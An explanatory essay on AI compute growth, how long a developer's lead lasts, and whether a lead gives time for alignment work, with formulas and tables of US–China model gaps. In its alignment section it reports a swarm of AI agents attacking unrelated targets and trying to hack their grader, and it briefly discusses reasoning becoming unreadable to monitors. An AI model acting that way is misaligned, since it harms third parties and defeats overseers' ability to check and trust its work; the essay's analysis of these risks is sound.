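# Compute growth, AI risk and whether a lead buys time for alignment research

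## What do a lead, compute growth and time for alignment mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is quickly becoming more capable, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system much more capable than people will do what its developers want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. A common argument about AI strategy is that a developer ahead of its rivals can slow down shortly before it builds a dangerous system, work on alignment while its rivals catch up, and then carry on. A developer level with its rivals has no time to do this, because if it stops, someone else builds the dangerous system first. On this argument, people who worry about AI should want a careful developer to be ahead.

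Companies have improved their AI systems largely by using more computing power, so growth in computing power brings dangerous systems closer. Rivals' computing power also grows, which affects how long they take to catch up.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how companies make such a model. Developers first collect an enormous number of examples, mostly from the internet, and filter them. Then, in pretraining, they run billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network, which is a mass of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When the network gets something wrong, an algorithm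 changes the strengths a little. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, but the model needs further training to be useful. Developers show it examples of the work they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a program that passes its tests, and penalizes bad ones. Deployment is the last stage, when the company puts the model to use. The company may sell access to the model or use it internally for its own research, where outsiders cannot see it.

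Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models. People measure it in chips or arithmetic operations, and by 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Finished models also use compute for every answer they give, and researchers use it for experiments to find out what works. Research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute.

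More compute can make a model better because it allows a bigger network, which can hold more patterns, and more training data, which contains more patterns to find. Doubling both the size of the network and the amount of data takes roughly four times the compute. Researchers found by experiment that performance improves with scale. The finding has held up well for overall performance, but it is much less help in predicting when a particular ability will appear. Since about 2024, developers have also had a second way to turn compute into capability. They train "reasoning" models to work through a problem in written steps before answering, and these models tend to do better on hard mathematics and science questions when given more compute per question.

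### Effective compute

Developers also learn to get more out of each chip, and software efficiency measures this gain. If a new training method reaches the old level of performance with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests.

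Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example. If a developer uses 3 times as much compute as before and its methods become 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. If that is normal growth for one year, normal growth over two years is 9 × 9 = 81 times, so Anthropic would count roughly an 81-fold rise within a single year as a doubling of the rate of progress.

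Effective compute is a useful measure, but it is less precise than it looks. Some new methods give models new abilities, which are hard to express as a saving on the old methods. Estimates of efficiency gains are also imprecise. A 2024 study put the yearly gain at between 2 and 6 times, which compounds to between 8 and 216 times over three years. Comparing two developers by effective compute therefore relies on an efficiency estimate that is mostly guesswork, even though the compute itself is fairly easy to count.

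### More chips, a better model, or months ahead

People say "lead" when they mean at least three different things, and a developer can have any of them without the others.

A lead may mean a compute advantage, which is the leader's compute divided by that of the next developer or country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put the share of global compute that has gone to the United States since 2022 at 72%, and China's at about 10%. That gives the United States roughly a sevenfold compute advantage over China. It doesn't give any particular company that advantage, because rival firms divide the American chips among themselves. The ratio between firms can also change quickly. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's only threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing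 by 4x per year*. If both rates held, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third every year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33).

Or they may mean a better model. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. But converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising. The index also ranks only the models that testers can access, so a company with a stronger model in internal use is further ahead than its score shows.

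For the argument about alignment, a lead has to be measured in time, because researchers need time to finish their work. The lead is then the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Outsiders tend to estimate a lead by how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. If that was eight months ago, the follower will need eight months to catch up only if it progresses at the speed the leader did, and a follower whose own compute is growing may well go faster.

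In practice, a developer can have one of these leads without another. A developer with a third of the leader's chips but methods three times as efficient has the same effective compute, so a large advantage in chips may give no advantage in models. A follower can also benefit from the leader's work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have fine-tuned very capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot take the follower past the leader's model, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can considerably shorten the time needed to catch up.

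How much time a lead gives for alignment also depends on who slows down. Suppose an American company is three months ahead of an American rival and nine months ahead of a Chinese one, which fits the ranges Amodei gave. If the company slows down alone, it can use only its three-month lead over the American rival. If every American developer slows down together, they can use the nine-month lead over the Chinese company. Writers who describe "the US lead" as time for alignment often assume a joint slowdown without saying so.

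### What the time is for, and what could cut it short

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A system can be very good at its work and still fail at this. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic harm.

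Most of the difficulty lies in the part of the definition about systems more capable than their developers. People can check the work of a system that knows less than they do. To study supervision of a system that knows more, researchers have a weak model stand in for people and supervise a strong one, then see how much of the strong model's ability survives. In one such experiment at Anthropic, the weak supervisor's own score set the floor, and the strong model's score after training on correct answers set the ceiling. The researchers tested how far above the floor they could get the strong model without those answers.

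Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei describes the range of activity this covers. At one end are jobs that AI has done inside companies for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says it has not happened yet. Some writers use "RSI" only for full RSI, which causes much confusion about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

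*When AI builds itself* describes an exercise that Anthropic repeats with every new model, which illustrates the middle of the range. Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to get the same result faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. The task is narrow and has a clear score, and people chose the goal. More broadly, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" here means doing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark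 put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a possible period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI software, with no need for new chips. If the AI systems doing a company's research find a way to run on half the compute, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. If this larger group then finds each further halving sooner than the last, progress accelerates without more chips. Progress does not accelerate if each halving is harder to find than the one before by enough to cancel out the extra researchers. Experiments could also slow progress, since they use compute and it can take a long time to learn whether a supposed improvement is real.

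In Anthropic's illustration, compute still triples each year, so an 81-fold rise in effective compute in one year would require software to become 27 times as efficient, instead of the usual 3 times. Much more progress would happen in three months of such an explosion than in three normal months, so the leader could end up far more capable than a follower only a few months behind.

### Where the idea comes from

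The idea that a short head start could matter so much predates today's AI companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces it to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who worked on it in the 2000s and 2010s. Work on AI races followed in the early 2010s, including a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which rival teams can trade safety for speed. Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that for years afterward few people in the field took slowing down seriously. She had heard one objection to it that resembles the argument about leads, which is that safety work may go best just before the dangerous system exists, so perhaps developers should get as close to it as they can and only then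 stop. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause, which Amodei thinks made little sense when models were so weak. Slowing down gained support in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei proposed a plan for pacing in September and an outline for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. ABC News reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported slowing down, while President Trump and other technology leaders pushed back. On December 1 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Amodei that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

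## Why would growth in compute raise the risk from AI?

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the largest runs now use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of four to six times a year. The estimates for recent runs are uncertain because the leading companies no longer disclose much about their training.

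The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but that slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

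| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | about 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing power per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

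OpenAI's often-quoted 2018 estimate, a doubling every 3.4 months, describes training runs between 2012 and 2018 and is now only of historical interest.

The growth rates differ because the training figure covers single runs at a few rich developers, while the sales figure covers every buyer in the world, including companies that use the chips to select advertisements. A developer's biggest run can outgrow world chip sales if the developer trains for longer, buys or rents a larger share of the world's chips, or gives more of its own chips to the run. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. That leaves 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold annual growth to explain, which is close to the growth in OpenAI's total computing power. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than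 the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes.

### Will compute growth slow down?

These trends can't continue forever. A training run much longer than a year makes little sense, and on current trends the longest runs could reach that length around 2029. A company's compute is also limited by the world's supply of chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the total. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

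Epoch AI also argues, based on figures from mid-2025, that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use. A developer that needs a few thousand chips can rent them within days. Buying tens of thousands takes about six months, and building a large data center takes one to two years. A developer spending around $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

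Because the returns are very uncertain, investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see whether it makes money, and then decide about the next one than to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Expanding in steps adds delays, and each decision takes longer as the projects get bigger. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. Extrapolating that growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for the delays.

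Not every project faces these delays. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could presumably build quickly too. Investors may also decide faster than the argument assumes, because revenue has grown quickly. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

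The leading developers have not slowed down so far. But by May 2026, yearly spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers run out of other companies' chips to take over, quadrupling their compute every year would require that spending to more than double every year. Compute growth will therefore probably slow around the end of the decade, unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth first. Three more years at the current rate before then would still multiply training compute by 125.

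### Dangerous capabilities may arrive before the safety work is ready

More compute lets developers build more capable models sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, though nobody knows the real number. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the capability arrives in about two and a half years. If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, it takes almost three and a half years. If training compute stops growing and software efficiency keeps tripling, it takes more than six years.

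In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom tentatively concluded that faster hardware progress is undesirable, mainly because it leaves less time to solve the control problem, his term for keeping a superintelligent system from doing things its makers do not want. It also leaves less time for civilization to become wiser. He also worried that abundant compute would let people build AI by brute force, trying huge numbers of possibilities and keeping what works, without understanding the result. Such systems might be harder to control than carefully designed ones.

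Bostrom thought his conclusion could reverse if humanity ran an extremely large risk each year of destroying itself by other means. If a superintelligence could end that risk, building one sooner would mean fewer years of exposure to it. He also doubted that anyone had much influence over the speed of hardware progress. That doubt is harder to defend now, at least about who gets the hardware, since the US government restricts which chips companies may sell to China.

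This argument depends on safety work gaining less from extra compute than capability work does, which is not obvious. Safety researchers also run experiments on chips, and they cannot study some failures until a model is capable enough to show them. But much of the work that makes AI safer requires people to understand surprising results, agree on standards and pass laws. The speed at which people do these things will not double every five months, as compute does.

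### Each capability gets cheaper and spreads

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown studied what happens after a capability first appears. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls over time. More people can then afford to reach that level, which the paper calls the access effect. Everyone, including the richest developers, can also reach a higher level for the same money, which it calls the performance effect.

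The cost of training a model to a given capability can fall very fast. A dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year, and if software efficiency also triples each year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $22 million in a year and about $1.1 million in three years. Estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from 2 to 6 times. The model would cost about $3.8 million in three years at the low end of that range and about $140,000 at the high end.

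The performance effect means that the companies that spend the most will usually stay ahead, so they will usually be the first to reach a dangerous capability. For a while, only they will have it. Pilz, Heim and Brown want those companies to test for dangers and share what they find, and governments to prepare defenses before the capability spreads. But once it has spread, a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if the leading companies have a better one.

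Many people will never need to train a model, because companies publish some of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anyone who downloads such a model can also remove its safeguards, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out.

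The spread has not yet caused obvious harm to the public. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll of adults would mostly miss attacks on companies and governments.

Cheap training is also a problem for alignment because it lets more companies build dangerous systems. If the number of companies rises from three to three hundred, an alignment method has to reach all three hundred, and the least careful of them may decide the outcome.

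### Compute speeds up software research

Better software comes partly from compute, so the two are not separate sources of progress. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive search. Before that run, a company experiments at many scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. With more compute, it can test more ideas and so find more good ones. For this reason, Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into an advantage in methods, though it said so while arguing for tighter export controls on chips.

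Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

Labor here means the work of people and AI systems. The exponents show how much each input helps when the other stays the same. If a company quadruples its research compute with the same labor, progress becomes 4<sup>0.45</sup> ≈ 1.9 times as fast. With the same compute, it needs about 3.5 times as much labor to double its speed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guesses at a very similar figure in a July 2026 note.

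The formula is best for comparing the two inputs at one moment. Over several years it overestimates progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and there is no sign that the speed of its software progress nearly doubled each time.

As AI systems take over more of the research, a company can use new chips both to run more AI researchers and to run their experiments. In the formula, doubling both research labor and the computing power for experiments doubles the speed of progress. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

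This also makes it hard to say how much progress is due to software. Epoch AI suggests that much of it may come from better training data, and that some new methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A developer that stopped adding compute would lose part of the benefit of these methods, so its software progress would probably slow. The estimate of six years in the earlier example, where compute stops growing but software keeps improving, is therefore probably too low.

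### How much of the recent progress is due to compute?

AI has recently been improving faster on several measures. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

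These are mostly software tasks that a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration it could measure was mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models by rewarding correct answers. Some of the speedup may therefore come from this kind of training and may not carry over to other work.

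Time horizons measure how fast models are improving, but not why. The best evidence on causes comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration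 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic probably also increased the compute it uses for experiments, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. Suppose software progress has doubled in speed. AI must then have made research labor 3.5 times as productive if research compute stayed the same, but only twice as productive if research compute also doubled. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

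Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

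By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". End-to-end means the whole process of making a better model, not just single steps such as writing code. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model had scored above the lab's usual trend, which the lab credited to more compute and organizational investment.

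Then, on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next ones. His statement and the earlier one in the lab's safety report could both be true, though they seem to conflict. If improvements are also getting harder to find, a lab could rely heavily on that help just to keep up its old pace. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less careful in an interview than the lab's researchers were in the report.

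There is good evidence of a speedup at Anthropic, but not of how much of it AI caused, and there is no comparable evidence of a speedup at Google DeepMind. The slowdown in compute that Epoch expects will slow AI progress less if AI assistance is already the main cause of the speedup than if research compute is a large part of it.

### Is compute the safest way for AI to progress?

Someone who accepts all of this can still prefer AI progress to come from compute, because the alternative may be progress from new ideas, which are harder to predict and control.

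A big data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI can list which site held the record for computing power at each point since August 2024, along with its owner and the company using it. A data center that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so outsiders already know that Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. A government could use those two years to prepare, and it wouldn't get that much notice of an advance that came from a new idea.

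Compute also grows fairly steadily, since companies have to buy and install the chips. By contrast, a new training method could make every existing chip several times as useful within weeks, which is one form of the problem known as a hardware overhang. Governments can also regulate chips more easily than ideas, which anyone can copy. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute suits regulation because officials can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because very few companies make the best chips.

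More compute might even lead to systems that are easier to inspect. If developers keep scaling up familiar methods, safety researchers can keep using the tools they built for earlier models. People can also read the written steps of today's reasoning models. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a new design could take this away by letting models reason in numbers that nobody can read. But they also warned that much more reinforcement learning, which takes more compute but no new design, could make the written reasoning less readable. Bostrom's concern about brute force applies here too, since modern neural networks are largely the product of brute force and nobody fully understands them.

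These are good reasons to prefer a year of progress from compute to a year of equal progress from a software breakthrough, but weaker reasons to welcome more compute, because more compute also makes software breakthroughs more likely. Even when compute grows steadily, particular abilities can appear unpredictably.

Counting a company's chips is also much easier than finding out what the company does with them. From outside, a data center used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to run thousands of AI researchers. Tadepalli thinks his findings favor regulations that restrict research compute, but to enforce them, inspectors would have to know which chips were being used for research.

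## How long does a lead last while everyone's compute grows?

Growth in compute brings dangerous systems closer and helps followers catch up. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but triples it every year, it will have as much as the leader has now in about two years. If it also improves its methods, it will match the leader's current capabilities sooner than that.

### The basic formula

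Suppose the leader has *r* times as much effective compute as the follower, and the follower's effective compute grows *g*-fold every year. After *t* years the follower has *g*<sup>*t*</sup> times what it has now, so it reaches the leader's present level when *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *r*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lead in years:

*t* = ln *r* ÷ ln *g*

The table applies the formula to several advantages. These are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. In the middle column, the follower's compute triples every year and its methods stay the same. In the last column, its methods also become three times as efficient each year.

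| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Lead if the follower grows 3× a year | Lead if the follower grows 9× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.4 months | 2.2 months |
| 2× | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| 7× | 21 months | 11 months |
| 11× | 26 months | 13 months |

The same advantage gives half as much time in the last column. Fast growth therefore hurts the plan to pause near the dangerous moment, because the moment comes sooner and the pause has to be shorter.

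Each extra month of lead requires a larger increase in the leader's compute advantage than the one before. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, doubling the ratio adds 3.8 months, whether the leader goes from 2 to 4 times the follower's effective compute or from 50 to 100 times. A leader with 11 times the follower's effective compute is 13 months ahead, and would need 121 times to double that lead.

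The formula leaves out the leader's growth because it measures how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level. That is the right measure if the leader stops. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same and so does the lead. If the leader's chips quadruple each year while the follower's triple, the lead grows by about a month and a half each year.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. This roughly agrees with the formula, which gives 13 months if compute grows ninefold a year and 25 months if it grows threefold.

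The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that growth is steady, and that both sides get better software at the same time. None of these assumptions is quite true. The third allows a ratio of chips to substitute for a ratio of effective compute.

Compute growth may slow. If it fell to 2.2-fold a year and efficiency still tripled, an elevenfold advantage would last about 15 months instead of 13. But Epoch AI found that the biggest computing projects take the longest to build, so a slowdown may affect the leader more than the follower. A follower that can buy chips freely may therefore reach the leader's present size faster than the leader can grow beyond it.

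### How the formula compares with the leads people claim

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic said US models were "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones in May 2026. It hoped that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also cited a study estimating that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

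At ninefold annual growth, an elevenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, which is near the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for. A 24-month lead would require an 81-fold advantage. Chips alone would therefore probably not give the United States a two-year lead without slower growth in China or methods that Chinese companies could not copy.

The elevenfold figure also compares countries, not companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic's advantage over other leading American companies is far smaller, if it has one. Having 1.5 times as much compute as they do would give it a lead of only about two months.

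That fits Amodei's estimate, quoted by StanislavKrym, that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. With ninefold growth a year, that would be an advantage of 3 to 9 times in effective compute.

### What do independent measurements find?

Several groups have run their own tests to find how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's. They include Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. CAISI tested a second Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

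| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
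| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap are similar partly because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

CAISI compares models much as examiners compare students who took different tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On this scale, the odds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

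The measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results, put it eight months behind. On a high-school mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

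*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

The gap may also be larger on long tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cybersecurity problems. It was almost seven months behind on a simulated company-network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. If that result is right, the lead may be longer for the sustained independent work that matters most in AI research.

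News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look very small. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University found the best US model led by 2.7% in March. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was lower. The figures evidently come from different measures, and none measures the gap in months.

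A single release can also change estimates of the lead. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of written answers. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) suggested that the US lead, assumed to be 6 to 12 months, might have collapsed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 but Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Government testers then found it well below the newest leading models on cybersecurity (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By late November the worry had reversed, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine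 months behind.

All these measurements probably understate the lead that matters for alignment, because they leave out unreleased models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies often take months to release a finished model, while Chinese companies keep improving theirs. If an American company holds a model back for three months and its Chinese rival releases at once, the real lead is about three months longer than the measured one.

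The best estimate for 2026 is therefore that Chinese companies were six to eight months behind on released models, and somewhat further behind on unreleased ones. For the sevenfold US advantage in compute, the formula gives a similar lead of 11 months at ninefold growth, or about 9 months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Followers may be slightly closer than you would expect from their chips, but growth rates are too uncertain to be sure.

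### Copying, theft and smuggling

Distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs, is probably the most useful shortcut for a follower. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which smaller models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, where R1 scored 72%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science questions.

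Teaching a model this way takes about 4 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such data.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several-fold, but less than tenfold. If it cuts it threefold, a leader's tenfold compute advantage shrinks to 3.3-fold in effect. With compute growing ninefold a year, that shortens the lead from 13 months to less than 7.

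But distilled models often do better on popular tests than on other work, and a follower still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on cybersecurity. A follower also cannot distill a model it cannot use, so a leader that pauses and keeps its strongest model private would lose less of its lead to distillation than one that keeps selling access.

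Followers can also copy methods. They read published papers, hire the leader's staff, or learn that something is possible and work out how to do it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for its version as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is very speculative.

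Followers gain less from copying methods because leaders copy too. American companies read Chinese papers. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, which helps them recruit. Even a follower that learns a new method immediately needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

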